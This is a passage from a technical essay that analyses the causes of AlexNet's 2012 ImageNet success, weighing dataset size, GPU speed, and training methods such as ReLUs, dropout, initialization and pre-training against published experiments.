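AlexNet's top-1 error on the 2010 contest images was 37.5%, compared with 45.7% for the best published rival. That 8.2-point lead is only slightly larger than the 7.6 points the network loses when training is limited to 500 images per category. At 250 per category, it loses almost 17 points. With a quarter of a million images, the Toronto group would probably have lost to older methods trained on the full set. This comparison is unfair to AlexNet, because the rivals would also have done worse with fewer images, and Yosinski and colleagues did not try a smaller network that might have suited the smaller sets better.

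The collapse at 100 images per category is harder to interpret. Accuracy fell to 0.1%, the same as random guessing, and the networks with 5 to 50 images per category did no better. But with only one or two images per category, accuracy was about 0.4%, according to the paper's table (the caption of the graph gives figures ten times as high). If too little data were the only problem, accuracy would not have been higher with fewer images. The researchers report that these runs converged poorly, and they had used the same settings for every dataset size. A carefully tuned CNN would surely have learned something from 100,000 photographs.

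Small datasets may also have hidden the advantage of learned filters over random ones. In 2009, Kevin Jarrett's group found that random filters worked almost as well as learned ones on Caltech 101. When Yosinski and colleagues put random filters in the first three or more layers of their network and trained the rest on ImageNet, accuracy fell nearly to the level of guessing. One explanation they offer is that Jarrett's trained networks overfitted the small dataset, which made random filters look good by comparison. The two networks also differed in depth and activation function, and the random filters might have worked better with other settings. If the overfitting explanation is right, researchers who compared methods on Caltech 101 could hardly have seen what a network gains by learning its own features, and ImageNet mattered as a test as well as a source of training examples.

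Other experiments examined whether the number of images or the number of categories mattered more. In *What Makes ImageNet Good for Transfer Learning?* (2016), Huh, Agrawal and Efros trained CNNs on parts of ImageNet and measured how useful the learned features were for other tasks. According to a summary by Chen Sun and colleagues at Google, training on fewer images made the features worse, but adding categories at random also tended to hurt. *Inter- and Intra-domain Knowledge Transfer for Related Tasks in Deep Character Recognition* (2020) reports that, in the same study, CNNs trained only on coarse categories could still help to tell fine ones apart. A network can therefore learn useful features from labels that carry far fewer than ten bits. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) describes the findings on the relative importance of categories and images per category as conflicting.

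### What additional images were worth

The Toronto group itself tried more data by training a network with one extra convolutional layer on the full ImageNet release and then on the contest images. Its top-5 error was 16.6%, against 18.2% for the ordinary network. Training on about twelve times as many images therefore came with a reduction of 1.6 points, some of which may be due to the extra layer. Averaging five networks trained only on the contest images reduced the error slightly more. In the winning entry, the two networks trained on extra data contributed at most 1.1 points of the 10.9-point lead.

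Krizhevsky and colleagues also tested a network of this kind on an older release of ImageNet with 8.9 million images in 10,184 categories, using half the images for training. Its top-5 error was 40.9%, compared with 60.9% for the best published result. This lead of 20 points was larger than the 8.7 points on the 2010 contest images because the task was harder and error rates were higher for every method. In both cases the network made about a third fewer errors than its best rival, although this training set was almost four times as large as the contest's.

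Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, looked for a general rule. Working at the Chinese company Baidu, they split large datasets into random subsets, each about twice as large as the one before, and searched for the best model size for each subset. They did this for translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition. In all four, the error followed a power law over a wide range:

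error = α × m^β,

where m is the number of training examples, α is a constant and β usually lies between −0.07 and −0.35. Doubling the data multiplies the error by 2^β, which cuts it by between 5% and 22%. To halve the error, one needs about seven times as much data at the favorable end of the range and about 20,000 times as much at the other. For translation, where β was about −0.13, the factor is over 200. The accuracies of the reduced AlexNets between 250 and 1,000 images per category correspond to a β of about −0.21, well within this range.

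Better model designs lowered α but left β unchanged, so a better method has the same effect as multiplying the amount of data by a fixed factor. By an estimate from the earlier table, AlexNet would have needed very roughly 40% of the images to match the best older method trained on all of them. Hestness and colleagues also found that the power law begins only above a certain amount of data, below which models do little better than guess. A researcher with less data than that can't tell from the results how well the same method would do with more.

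In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) took the experiment much further than the Toronto group could, using an internal Google collection of 300 million images in 18,291 categories. A program had assigned the labels, and about a fifth of them were wrong. They trained ResNet-101, a CNN with 101 layers, on the whole collection and on random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million images. Four passes through the full set took two months on 50 GPUs. When they used the trained network as the starting point for finding objects in photographs, its score rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training images, so each tenfold increase added a similar amount.

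The gain on the ImageNet contest task was modest. ResNet-101 had a top-5 error of 6.1% when it was trained only on the 1.2 million contest images, and 5.3% when it was first trained on the 300 million. A single AlexNet trained on the same 1.2 million images had reached 18.2%. Five years of better methods and faster hardware therefore cut the error by about 12 points with the same images, while 250 times as many images cut it by less than one. Error was probably harder to reduce once it was already low, and Sun and colleagues believe they underestimated the effect of data because they took their training settings from work with a million images. The benefit was larger in other tasks. The score on one standard object detection test rose from 76.3 to 81.4.

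The number of categories mattered little in this experiment. With 30 million images, labels from about 1,000 categories gave a score of 31.2 and labels from all 18,000 gave 31.9. The size of the network mattered more. Training on the 300 million images instead of ImageNet improved object detection by 1.9 points for a 50-layer network and 3 points for a 152-layer network. A network of AlexNet's size might have gained little from such a collection in 2012. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) reports a further gain from a version of the collection with nearly 3 billion images. The gain appeared before the model had been trained on as many images as the smaller set contains, so less overfitting cannot be the only reason more data helps.

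Carefully checked labels can partly make up for having fewer pictures. In *Learning Visual Features from Large Weakly Supervised Data* (2015), Armand Joulin and colleagues trained AlexNet on pictures from Flickr, using users' tags as labels, and found that it needed tens of millions of photographs to learn good features. Because Li's group had paid three people to check each picture, AlexNet could learn good features from a dataset small enough for two graphics cards to process in a week.

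### Other methods had the same images

The older methods did not improve sharply in 2010, which suggests that labeled images alone were not enough. Eleven teams entered the first contest that year, and the winner used support vector machines. In her memoir, Li calls it only a slight improvement on the best work elsewhere. Fewer teams entered in 2011, and another system based on support vector machines won, barely beating the 2010 result. Li began to wonder whether ImageNet was too much for most algorithms and whether, "if ImageNet was a bet," she had lost it. The older methods' error rates stayed above 25% through 2012.

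The dataset was therefore not sufficient, but it may still have been necessary. A CNN could have needed the images more than its rivals did, and the runs with fewer images suggest that it needed most of them. The Toronto group also spent about half of the two-year wait on trial runs, so the real delay was shorter.

After 2012, CNNs kept improving without new data. Howard's *Some Improvements on Deep Convolutional Neural Network Based Image Classification* describes a 2013 contest entry that reached a 13.55% error rate with no outside images. AlexNet's 15.3% had relied on the full ImageNet release. The 2013 entry beat it by using more varied transformations of the training images and adding models that worked at higher resolution.

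Li gives the dataset less credit than Krizhevsky and colleagues do with their phrase "essential missing ingredient." She said at the Computer History Museum that three elements of modern AI had come together for the first time: neural networks, big data in the form of ImageNet, and GPU computing. She does not say which of the three had been holding back the other two.

### Speech and drug molecules

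Speech recognition turned to deep networks at about the same time as vision, but its large datasets were much older. The Switchboard corpus of transcribed telephone conversations dates from the early 1990s, and its standard training set contains about 300 hours of speech. In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (2011), Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu of Microsoft trained a deep network on this set. Its word error rate on a test of telephone speech was 18.5%, compared with 27.4% for an older system trained on the same recordings.

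A speech network of this kind classifies each hundredth of a second of sound, so 300 hours give more than 100 million labeled examples. This number is not directly comparable to ImageNet's 1.2 million, because neighboring examples are very similar and a program assigns their labels by matching the transcript to the recording. Still, speech researchers had the recordings for almost twenty years before a deep network made good use of them, so the last missing ingredient in speech must have been something other than labeled data, possibly GPUs. Hinton's group trained a speech network with CUDA in 2009, and Understanding AI reports that the quality of the results surprised him.

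In the autumn of 2012 a team led by George Dahl, a student of Hinton's, also won a contest run by the drug company Merck. The task was to predict from a molecule's chemical structure how strongly it would act on various biological targets. The fifteen datasets ranged from about 2,000 to about 50,000 molecules each. Deep networks could therefore beat established methods with no more examples than the vision datasets of the 2000s contained.

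The Merck contestants received each molecule as a list of thousands of numerical descriptors designed by chemists, so the network did not have to learn features from raw measurements, as an image network learns edges and shapes from pixels. Learning from pixels probably requires more examples, so the Merck result is little evidence of how many images AlexNet needed. It does show that deep networks did not always need datasets with millions of labels.

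### Do breakthroughs follow datasets?

In *Datasets Over Algorithms* (Edge, 2016), Alexander Wissner-Gross argued for the importance of data across the whole field. He looked at how old the main algorithm and the main dataset were at the time of each of six famous results.

| Result | Age of algorithm (years) | Age of dataset (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | 10 | 3 |
| Deep Blue beats Kasparov at chess, 1997 | 14 | 6 |
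| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| Watson wins *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet classifies ImageNet objects, 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's program plays Atari games, 2015 | 23 | 2 |

The algorithms were on average 18 years old and the datasets less than three. Wissner-Gross suggests that datasets may have been the limiting factor and that the algorithms needed for future breakthroughs may already be published but unused. If so, research funders would do better to pay for new datasets than for new algorithms.

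Wissner-Gross's averages are correct, but several of his cases are doubtful. He describes the 1994 result as human-level recognition of spontaneous speech, but the dataset consisted of people reading newspaper articles aloud. In 2011, the older type of system still got more than a quarter of the words wrong in telephone conversations. He also leaves out the custom chips that Deep Blue depended on to examine about 200 million chess positions a second. The Atari "dataset" is a simulator, so a program can generate more data for as long as it keeps playing.

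The way he assigns dates also favors his conclusion. He dates an algorithm from its first publication, even though in nearly every case he says the winning system used a variant of it. But he dates Watson's documents from their last update, one year before the contest, although they included Wikipedia, which started in 2001. Part of the dataset would be ten years old if he dated it from first publication, and most of the algorithms would be almost new if he dated them from their last update.

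For AlexNet, the conclusion depends heavily on these choices. If the key algorithm is the 1989 CNN, it was 23 years old in 2012, when the contest dataset was two years old. Dropout, if it counts as the key algorithm instead, was only a few months old and newer than the data. The GTX 580 cards were slightly less than two years old, so the same reasoning would also make hardware a limiting factor.

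A more basic objection is that Wissner-Gross started from successes and looked for a dataset behind each one, so his table could not include datasets that never led to a breakthrough. A fairer test would list datasets and algorithms when they are published and count how many lead to a major result within, say, three years. Switchboard would then count against his argument. Datasets also tend to be new at the time of a breakthrough because researchers build benchmarks when the old ones have become too easy or a harder task begins to look feasible.

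Jack Morris, a researcher at Cornell, made a similar argument in *There Are No New Ideas in AI… Only New Datasets* (2025). He links four advances to new sources of data: deep networks for images to ImageNet, large language models to internet text, chatbots to people's ratings of answers, and reasoning models to programs that check whether an answer is correct. His argument doesn't depend on the ages of algorithms, so it avoids the problem with Wissner-Gross's dates. But Morris also starts from successes, and in his first example, ImageNet, competing methods had the same data for two years and gained little from it.

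## Algorithms: what had changed since the 1990s

Any team that entered the ImageNet contest in 2010 or 2011 had the images and could have bought the graphics cards. AlexNet also required a working method for training an eight-layer network, which researchers in the 1990s mostly lacked. Researchers developed that method between 2006 and 2012, partly from new techniques and partly from ideas published decades earlier.

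### Why the error signal fades

Backpropagation carries the error signal back through the layers. At each neuron, it multiplies the signal by the weight of the connection and by the slope of the neuron's function, which is how much the output changes relative to a small change in the input. A traditional function was the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−x), an S-shaped curve that turns any input into a number between 0 and 1. Its slope is s × (1 − s), where s is the output, and is never more than 0.25.

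Suppose a network has eight layers with one sigmoid neuron each, and every weight is 1. Even if each neuron is at the steepest point of its curve, a signal that has passed back through all eight keeps only

0.25^8 ≈ 0.000015

of its original size, or one part in 65,536. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, so the first layer barely learns.

The gradient shrinks more when neurons saturate, meaning that they operate near a flat end of the sigmoid curve. At an input of 5, the sigmoid's output is 0.993 and its slope is 0.0066. Two such neurons shrink the gradient more than seven neurons at their steepest point. A weight of 4 would cancel a slope of 0.25, but large weights also produce large inputs, which push neurons toward the flat ends. François Fleuret says in his lecture slides *Parameter initialization* that the gradient vanishes exponentially with depth if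 the weights are badly scaled or the neurons saturate.

The hyperbolic tangent (tanh) is another S-shaped function, with outputs between −1 and 1. Its slope reaches 1 at an input of zero, so it avoids the ceiling of 0.25, but it also saturates. A ReLU has a slope of exactly 1 for every positive input, however large, so the slopes don't weaken a signal passing back through eight active ReLUs. For negative inputs the slope is 0 and blocks the signal, but in a layer with thousands of neurons the signal can pass through others.

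### How large the starting weights should be

ReLUs address the shrinkage caused by the slopes, but the weights can also shrink the error signal. Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, worked out how large the random starting weights should be. If every layer has n neurons, each neuron receives n error signals from the layer above, each multiplied by a random weight, and many of them cancel. The variance of the signal (roughly its typical size squared) changes by a factor of n × Var(W) at each layer, where Var(W) is the variance of the weights.

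The common rule drew each weight at random from the range between −1/√n and 1/√n. Such weights have a variance of 1/(3n), so the factor is 1/3. After eight layers, the typical size of the signal is 1/81 of what it was. Keeping it constant requires a factor of 1. When neighboring layers differ in width, the condition for signals going forward conflicts with the one for signals going back, so Glorot and Bengio proposed a compromise:

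Var(W) = 2 / (n_below + n_above),

where the two numbers are the widths of the layers that the weights connect.

This calculation holds only at the start of training, and only for neurons near the middle of their curve. In Glorot and Bengio's measurements, a layer of tanh neurons shrank small changes in its input to about half their size under the old rule and to 0.8 of their size under the new one. Over eight layers, that would leave 0.4% of the change under the old rule and 17% under the new one.

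They then trained networks with five hidden layers on several tasks. In one, a program drew triangles, parallelograms and ellipses, and the network had to name the one or two shapes in each picture. The program could supply as many examples as the network needed. Two other tasks used small photographs, with 40,000 training images from CIFAR-10 and 90,000 from ImageNet.

| Neuron function and starting weights | Test error, drawn shapes | Test error, CIFAR-10 | Test error, small ImageNet pictures |
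|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, old rule | 82.6% | 57.3% | 70.7% |
| Tanh, old rule | 27.2% | 55.9% | 70.6% |
| Tanh, new rule | 15.6% | 52.9% | 68.6% |

On the drawn shapes, the sigmoid network did little better than guessing among nine possible answers. Glorot and Bengio argue that the lower layers at first produce outputs unrelated to the correct answer, and training reduces their influence by pushing the outputs of the last hidden layer toward 0. The sigmoid curve is flat near an output of 0, so the layer saturates and blocks the training signal to the layers below. In a network with four hidden layers, the last one came out of saturation after long training, but with five it never did. Tanh avoids this problem because its curve is steepest at 0.

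On the photographs, the better function and the better starting weights together lowered the error by only two to four points. These networks were not convolutional and had few images to learn from, so overfitting may have hidden much of the benefit. On the drawn shapes, the number of examples also made a large difference once the method worked. The tanh network with the new weights had an error of 50.5% with 100,000 shapes and 15.6% with an unlimited supply.

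Glorot and Bengio also found that the simple account of fading signals is incomplete. The gradient for a weight is the error signal multiplied by the weight's input. Under the old rule, inputs shrink on the way up just as error signals shrink on the way down, so the weight gradients started out about equal in all layers. These gradients became unequal during training, which may slow learning. Glorot and Bengio say that many of their observations remain unexplained.

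AlexNet did not use the new formula. Its starting weights in every layer came from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01, according to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. Between its two layers of 4,096 neurons, that was close to the old rule, which gives 0.009, while the new formula gives 0.016. In all five convolutional layers, the starting weights were smaller than even the old rule would have made them. The group added a constant of 1 to the inputs of many neurons so that the ReLUs started with positive inputs, which sped up early learning. AlexNet learned even though its starting weights were too small by the standard of 2010, the fault Hinton had found in earlier networks.

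### The detour through unsupervised pre-training

From 2006, unsupervised pre-training gave researchers another way to start training deep networks. *Why does unsupervised pre-training help deep learning?* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2010) describes how each layer in turn learns to represent the main variations in its inputs. In one version, the autoencoder, each layer learns to encode its input so that the input can be reconstructed from the code.

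Yann LeCun's group at New York University turned to this technique because the group had too few labeled examples. In lecture slides titled *Deep Learning* (LeCun, 2008), he wrote that CNNs trained only on labeled data already worked very well when there were many examples. On distorted handwritten digits, their error rate was 0.40%, compared with 0.67% for support vector machines. But the same kind of network did badly on Caltech 101, with 30 training images per category, and LeCun wrote "OUCH!" above those results in *Learning Invariant Feature Hierarchies* (LeCun, 2009). LeCun, Kavukcuoglu and Farabet (2010) presented unsupervised learning and new neuron functions as ways to train CNNs with very few labels.

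Bengio's group had a different reason for pre-training. Glorot and Bengio cite experiments in which it kept helping even as the training set grew very large. If this had held for every kind of network, the obstacle would have been optimization itself, and ImageNet would not have made pre-training unnecessary.

### Networks that no longer needed it

Work on neuron functions raised doubts about pre-training. Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2009) combined rectification with local contrast normalization, which rescales each output relative to its neighbors. With both steps, a network with two stages of random, untrained filters recognized almost 63% of the test images in Caltech 101. Pre-training followed by training with labels raised this to just over 65%, a gain of only about two percentage points.

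Jarrett's group obtained this result, which people often cite in support of ReLUs, by taking the absolute value of a tanh. A tanh flattens out at both ends, so it can saturate. Random filters also need no error signal. The benefit must therefore have come mainly from better features, and the study provides little evidence about vanishing gradients.

In *Rectified Linear Units Improve Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2010), Nair and Hinton arrived at the ReLU through work on pre-training. The restricted Boltzmann machines then used for pre-training had neurons that were either on or off. Nair and Hinton replaced each neuron with infinitely many copies that had the same weights but increasingly high thresholds. A larger input switches on more copies, so their total rises roughly in proportion to the input. A ReLU with added noise approximates that total. The new neurons learned better features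 than the on/off ones for recognizing toy objects in NORB, a set of photographs against cluttered backgrounds, and for checking whether two photographs show the same face.

A year later, Glorot, Bordes and Bengio made the decisive comparison in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (2011). They trained networks with two or three hidden layers on four image datasets, each with and without pre-training. The pre-training used autoencoders that had to restore images with some pixels blacked out.

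| Dataset | Training images | ReLU, labels only | ReLU, pre-trained | Tanh, labels only | Tanh, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 50,000 | 1.43% | 1.20% | 1.57% | 1.16% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50.86% | 49.96% | 52.62% | 50.79% |
| NORB | 233,000 | 16.40% | 16.46% | 19.29% | 17.66% |
| Distorted characters (NISTP) | 82 million | 32.64% | 32.86% | 36.46% | 35.89% |

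The figures are test error rates. On the two large datasets, the ReLU networks did slightly better without pre-training, while the tanh networks still benefited from it. On the two small datasets, pre-training helped both kinds of network. When Glorot and colleagues used only part of NORB's labels, pre-training helped the ReLU network a great deal, but this advantage disappeared as they added more labels. Pre-training helped the tanh network however many labels they used.

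Pre-training therefore became unnecessary only with both plentiful labels and ReLUs, which also reconciles LeCun's reason for adopting the technique with Bengio's. A text experiment in the same paper fits this pattern. With 10,000 labeled restaurant reviews and 300,000 unlabeled ones, a ReLU network predicted star ratings with a typical error of 0.75 stars after pre-training and no better than 0.83 without it.

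Glorot and colleagues also tested whether the ReLU's sharp corner was a problem, which was an old worry. On NORB, they compared the ReLU with a smooth curve that they made gradually sharper. The error fell at every step, from 17.7% for the smoothest version to 16.5% for the sharpest, and the true ReLU had the lowest error at 16.4%.

Their conclusion was less settled at the time than it looks now. Nair and Hinton had found that pre-training still helped ReLU networks on NORB, reducing the error from 17.6% to below 16%. Glorot and colleagues thought the two sets of results were compatible because the pre-training methods differed. Their networks also had far fewer layers than AlexNet. But LeCun's group had come to a similar view by November 2011. In *What is the Best Feature Learning Procedure in Hierarchical Recognition Architectures*, a manuscript posted only in 2016, Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu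 and colleagues wrote that recent results suggested pre-training brought little improvement when a network had the right neuron functions.

AlexNet was a much larger demonstration, but opinion changed slowly. In *Deep Learning Comes of Age*, a 2013 news article in *Communications of the ACM*, LeCun attributes one wave of excitement to unsupervised learning in deep networks and another to CNNs trained with labels. John Platt of Microsoft Research says in the article that networks with purely random starting weights used to "get lost" and that pre-training pushes them in the right direction. The article also reports that the Toronto network, which started from purely random weights, had won the contest.

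### What the parts of AlexNet were worth

Krizhevsky and colleagues measured several of AlexNet's components by comparing versions of the network with and without them.

Response normalization divides each neuron's output by an amount that grows with the outputs of neighboring filters at the same position in the image, so a strong response in one filter dampens the others. It lowered the top-1 error by 1.4 percentage points and the top-5 error by 1.2. In a four-layer network for CIFAR-10, it cut the error from 13% to 11%.

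Pooling replaces a small neighborhood of one filter's outputs with a single number, which in AlexNet was the largest of them. Earlier networks usually kept these neighborhoods separate, but AlexNet made them overlap by using neighborhoods three positions wide and spacing them two positions apart. Compared with separate neighborhoods two positions wide, this lowered the top-1 error by 0.4 percentage points and the top-5 error by 0.3.

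The third measured component is color augmentation, which slightly changes the color balance of each training image every time the network trains on it. The changes follow the main directions in which colors vary across the training set, so they imitate changes in the brightness and color of the light. Color augmentation reduced the top-1 error by more than one percentage point.

At test time, the program also cut ten overlapping crops from each image, five of them mirrored, and averaged the network's predictions. Compared with a single prediction per image, this reduced the top-1 error from 39.0% to 37.5% and the top-5 error from 18.3% to 17.0%.

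These four gains add up to about 4.3 points of top-1 error, though the sum is only a rough guide because the components' effects can overlap. By this estimate, AlexNet without all four would have had a top-1 error of about 42% on the 2010 images, still well below the 45.7% of its best published rival.

Krizhevsky and colleagues describe ReLUs, random crops and dropout as indispensable but give no error rate for any of them. They also found that weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly toward zero at each step, was important for learning, but they give no figure for that either.

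Krizhevsky and colleagues could measure the effect of refinements such as response normalization more easily than the effect of essentials such as dropout, random crops and ReLUs. A network without response normalization still trains well, so the difference in error is easy to interpret. A network without dropout or random crops is too large for its data, and a fair comparison would need a new design and new settings. A network without ReLUs trains more slowly, so the result would depend on how long the experimenter trained it. Adding up the published numbers therefore understates what the methods contributed.

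"ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" reports that removing any of the middle layers lowered top-1 accuracy by about two percentage points, although no convolutional layer has more than 1% of the network's weights. A shallower network would have avoided much of the trouble with training signals fading between layers, but it would have been less accurate.

### Which parts were new

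| Component | Earlier history | Effect in the AlexNet paper |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Fukushima in 1975; revived from 2009 to 2011 | Six times faster training in a small network; no error rate |
| Shifted and mirrored images | Distorted digits by 2003 | Substantial overfitting without them; no error rate |
| Dropout | 2012 | Substantial overfitting without it; no error rate |
| Response normalization | A related method in 2009 | 1.4 points top-1 |
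| Overlapping pooling | Pooling by the largest value by 2007 | 0.4 points top-1 |
| Color augmentation | Described with AlexNet in 2012 | More than 1 point top-1 |

The group that introduced distorted digits in 2003 included Platt and two people who helped put a neural network on a graphics card in 2005. Pooling by the largest value appears in *Unsupervised Learning of Invariant Feature Hierarchies with Applications to Object Recognition*, a 2007 paper by Ranzato, Huang and colleagues in LeCun's group. Even the switch from mean squared error to cross-entropy, one of the two algorithmic changes that Goodfellow and colleagues single out, was old. Glorot and Bengio found that cross-entropy worked much better for classification, and note that Solla and others had reported this in 1988.

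Dropout is the only indispensable component on the list that dates from 2012. For each training image, the program sets each neuron's output in two of the last layers to zero with a probability of one half. A neuron can't rely on any particular other neuron, so it has to learn something useful alongside many different sets of neurons. Each image in effect trains a different, thinner network, and all of these networks share the same weights. At test time every neuron is active and the program halves the outputs to compensate, which approximates averaging an enormous number of networks.

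Random crops also multiply the training set. A 224-by-224-pixel crop can be taken from about a thousand positions in a 256-by-256 image, and mirroring doubles the number to 2,048. The copies are so similar that they help far less than 2,048 times as many photographs would. But they added almost no training time, because the CPU prepared them while the graphics cards worked on the previous batch.

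### Converting methods into years of hardware

The speedup from ReLUs can be compared with the speedup from a faster chip because Krizhevsky and colleagues measured it. They trained a four-layer CNN on CIFAR-10 once with ReLUs and once with tanh neurons, choosing each version's learning rate separately so that it would train as fast as possible. The ReLU version reached a training error of 25% six times faster than the tanh version.

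A sixfold speed-up is about 2.6 doublings (log₂ 6), or about five years of progress if hardware doubles in speed every two years. If the same speed-up applied to AlexNet, a tanh version would have needed about 33 days per run instead of five and a half. That falls between the seven weeks the ReLU version would have taken on a 2007 graphics card and the three weeks it would have taken on Krizhevsky's card from 2009. In a year, the group could have completed 11 runs one after another instead of 66.

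Dropout doubles training time, which cancels one doubling of hardware speed, or two of the five years. Together, the two changes make training three times as fast, equivalent to about three years of hardware progress. But dropout is meant to get better results from a given number of labeled images, so measuring only its effect on speed understates its value.

The effect of the measured components can also be expressed in labeled images. In Yosinski's experiments, the error of reduced versions of AlexNet fell as they received more images per category. At that rate, response normalization would reduce error as much as about 20% more labeled images, and response normalization, overlapping pooling and color augmentation together as much as about 40% more. Li's group could have supplied these images at a modest cost, whereas a laboratory can get five years of hardware progress early only by using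 more cards.

The figure of five years applies only roughly to ImageNet. Krizhevsky and colleagues warn that the size of the effect varies with network design, and claim only that ReLUs are consistently several times faster. A threefold advantage would correspond to about three years. But AlexNet has twice as many layers as the test network, and losses multiply from layer to layer, so its advantage might also have been larger than sixfold. AlexNet also used dropout, which changes training speed, while the test network had no protection against overfitting.

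The experiment also measured the time to reach a fixed error on the training images, whereas a contest depends on the final error on new images. Faster hardware can fully replace the ReLU only if a tanh network eventually reaches the same accuracy. If the tanh network settles at a worse result, as it did on all four of Glorot's datasets when trained with labels only, no number of years of hardware progress makes up the difference.

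Deep networks worked well for speech recognition even without ReLUs. They were already the standard method, typically with sigmoid neurons, when Zeiler, Ranzato and colleagues replaced the sigmoids with ReLUs in *On Rectified Linear Units For Speech Processing* (2013). The change made training faster and simpler, and the networks did better on new recordings. But speech researchers had already overcome the difficulty of training deep networks by other means, including pre-training, which had been available since 2006.

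### What became of the components

In a 2017 commentary on AlexNet in *Communications of the ACM*, Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher who had been skeptical of neural networks before 2012, credits technical innovations such as the ReLU but says that large labeled datasets and GPU computing also deserve much of the credit. He writes that fears of overfitting had proved exaggerated. Researchers had newer techniques such as batch normalization, which rescales a neuron's inputs using averages over a batch of training images, and he writes that "dropout is not so crucial any more." AlexNet's response normalization fell out of use, but ReLUs and close variants remained the usual choice in vision networks.

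Dropout still mattered in 2012, since batch normalization did not appear until 2015. Later networks that did without dropout still needed some protection against overfitting. Their designers provided it in other ways, such as using far fewer weights in the last layers, where AlexNet had applied dropout.

Dropout's later decline weakens the claim that its invention determined the timing. If several techniques can reduce overfitting, a group without dropout in 2012 could have trained a smaller network, used stronger weight decay or averaged more models. Each would probably have lowered accuracy somewhat, but AlexNet led by 8.7 points of top-5 error on the 2010 images.

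The ReLU has a stronger claim to lasting importance, but it was less novel, since Fukushima's version was 37 years old. Until 2011, someone planning a large CNN had good reason to think that it would need pre-training. Krizhevsky himself had used 1.6 million unlabeled pictures to pre-train a CNN with ReLUs for CIFAR-10 in 2010. The evidence changed in 2011, when Glorot and colleagues published their comparison. Sutskever persuaded Krizhevsky to try ImageNet that same year.

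## Experiments that try to separate the causes

Graphics cards, labeled image datasets and training methods all improved in the years just before 2012, so the dates alone can't show how much each contributed. Several researchers have run experiments that hold some of these factors fixed and change the others, mostly on tasks much smaller than ImageNet.

### Old methods on a new graphics card

Cireşan, Meier and colleagues in Lugano, Switzerland, asked whether neural networks needed all the refinements of the previous twenty years. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), they trained plain networks, in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the layer below, on the 60,000 training digits of MNIST, without convolution, unsupervised pre-training or ReLUs. Each network started from random weights and learned by ordinary backpropagation on one GTX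 280 graphics card.

Before each pass through the digits, the program slightly rotated or slanted each one, changed its size and added elastic distortions that imitate the effect of unsteady hand muscles. The networks therefore rarely received the same image twice. Cireşan's group says this is why a network with 12 million weights could learn from 60,000 digits without overfitting.

| Hidden layers | Weights (millions) | Training time (hours) | Test error |
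|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.34 | 23.4 | 0.49% |
| 3 | 3.26 | 44.2 | 0.46% |
| 4 | 6.69 | 66.7 | 0.41% |
| 5 | 12.11 | 114.5 | 0.35% |
| 9 | 8.86 | 107.7 | 0.44% |

The best network misclassified 35 of the 10,000 test digits, an error rate of 0.35%. The previous records were 0.39%, by a CNN with pre-training, and 0.40%, by a CNN without it. Cireşan and colleagues call their result significantly better, but a difference of four digits could easily be chance, so it is safer to say that the plain network matched the records. It is more informative to compare it with a plain network from 2003, which had a single hidden layer of 800 neurons and an error rate of 0.70%, twice as high.

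The graphics card trained these networks 40 times as fast as the computer's main processor, which would have needed about 190 days to train the best one. The group estimates that processor cores were at least 20 times slower when researchers first tried plain networks on MNIST in the 1990s, so the same run would have taken more than ten years. Getting below 1% error took much less time, under two hours on the card even for the large networks. Cireşan and colleagues conclude that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software."

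Not everything in the recipe was old, however. The elastic distortions date from 2003, and the neuron function was a stretched version of tanh from a 1998 paper by LeCun's group. The starting weights were also better than the usual ones. They came from the range between −0.05 and 0.05, which for layers of 1,000 neurons gives

n × Var(W) = 1,000 × 0.05² / 3 ≈ 0.83.

The stretched tanh has a slope of 1.14 at its center, which multiplies the variance by another 1.31. The product is 1.09, and a signal keeps its size from layer to layer when the product is 1. With the common rule of the time, the product would have been 0.44, and a signal would have shrunk to about 2% of its original size after nine layers. Cireşan and colleagues don't explain why they chose their range. Someone with an equally fast machine in 1990 would still have had to find suitable starting weights by luck or by trial and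 error.

The experiment was also much smaller in scale than ImageNet. The card made up to 5 billion weight updates a second, at roughly six operations each, so the longest run took about 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP, a fortieth of AlexNet's training compute. New training examples are also unusually easy to make for digits, because a slanted 4 is a plausible new 4, while no simple distortion turns a photograph of one dog into a photograph of another. Since the group didn't run CNNs or pre-trained networks on the same card, the results don't show how much those methods would have improved with 40 times the speed.

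Faster hardware also made it practical to train several networks and combine them. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011) describes a committee in which each network received the digits with a different correction for width or slant. Together, the networks beat every previously published method.

### New methods on a network from 1989

In *Deep Neural Nets* (2022), Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the CNN that LeCun's group had used in 1989 to read handwritten zip codes, kept its size, and replaced the old training methods with newer ones. The network had only 9,760 weights and was trained on 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels. Training took three days on a 1989 workstation and 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop.

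The original images appear to be lost, so he shrank digits from MNIST to the same size. He also had to guess some details, such as some of the connections between two layers. His copy had a test error of 4.09%, compared with 5.00% in the original paper. He then made the following changes, keeping each one as he added the next.

| Change | Passes through the images | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 1989 network | 23 | 4.09% |
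| Cross-entropy instead of mean squared error | 23 | 4.38% |
| A modern optimizer (AdamW) with slight weight decay | 23 | 3.59% |
| Random shifts of up to one pixel | 60 | 2.19% |
| Dropout, and ReLUs instead of tanh | 80 | 1.59% |

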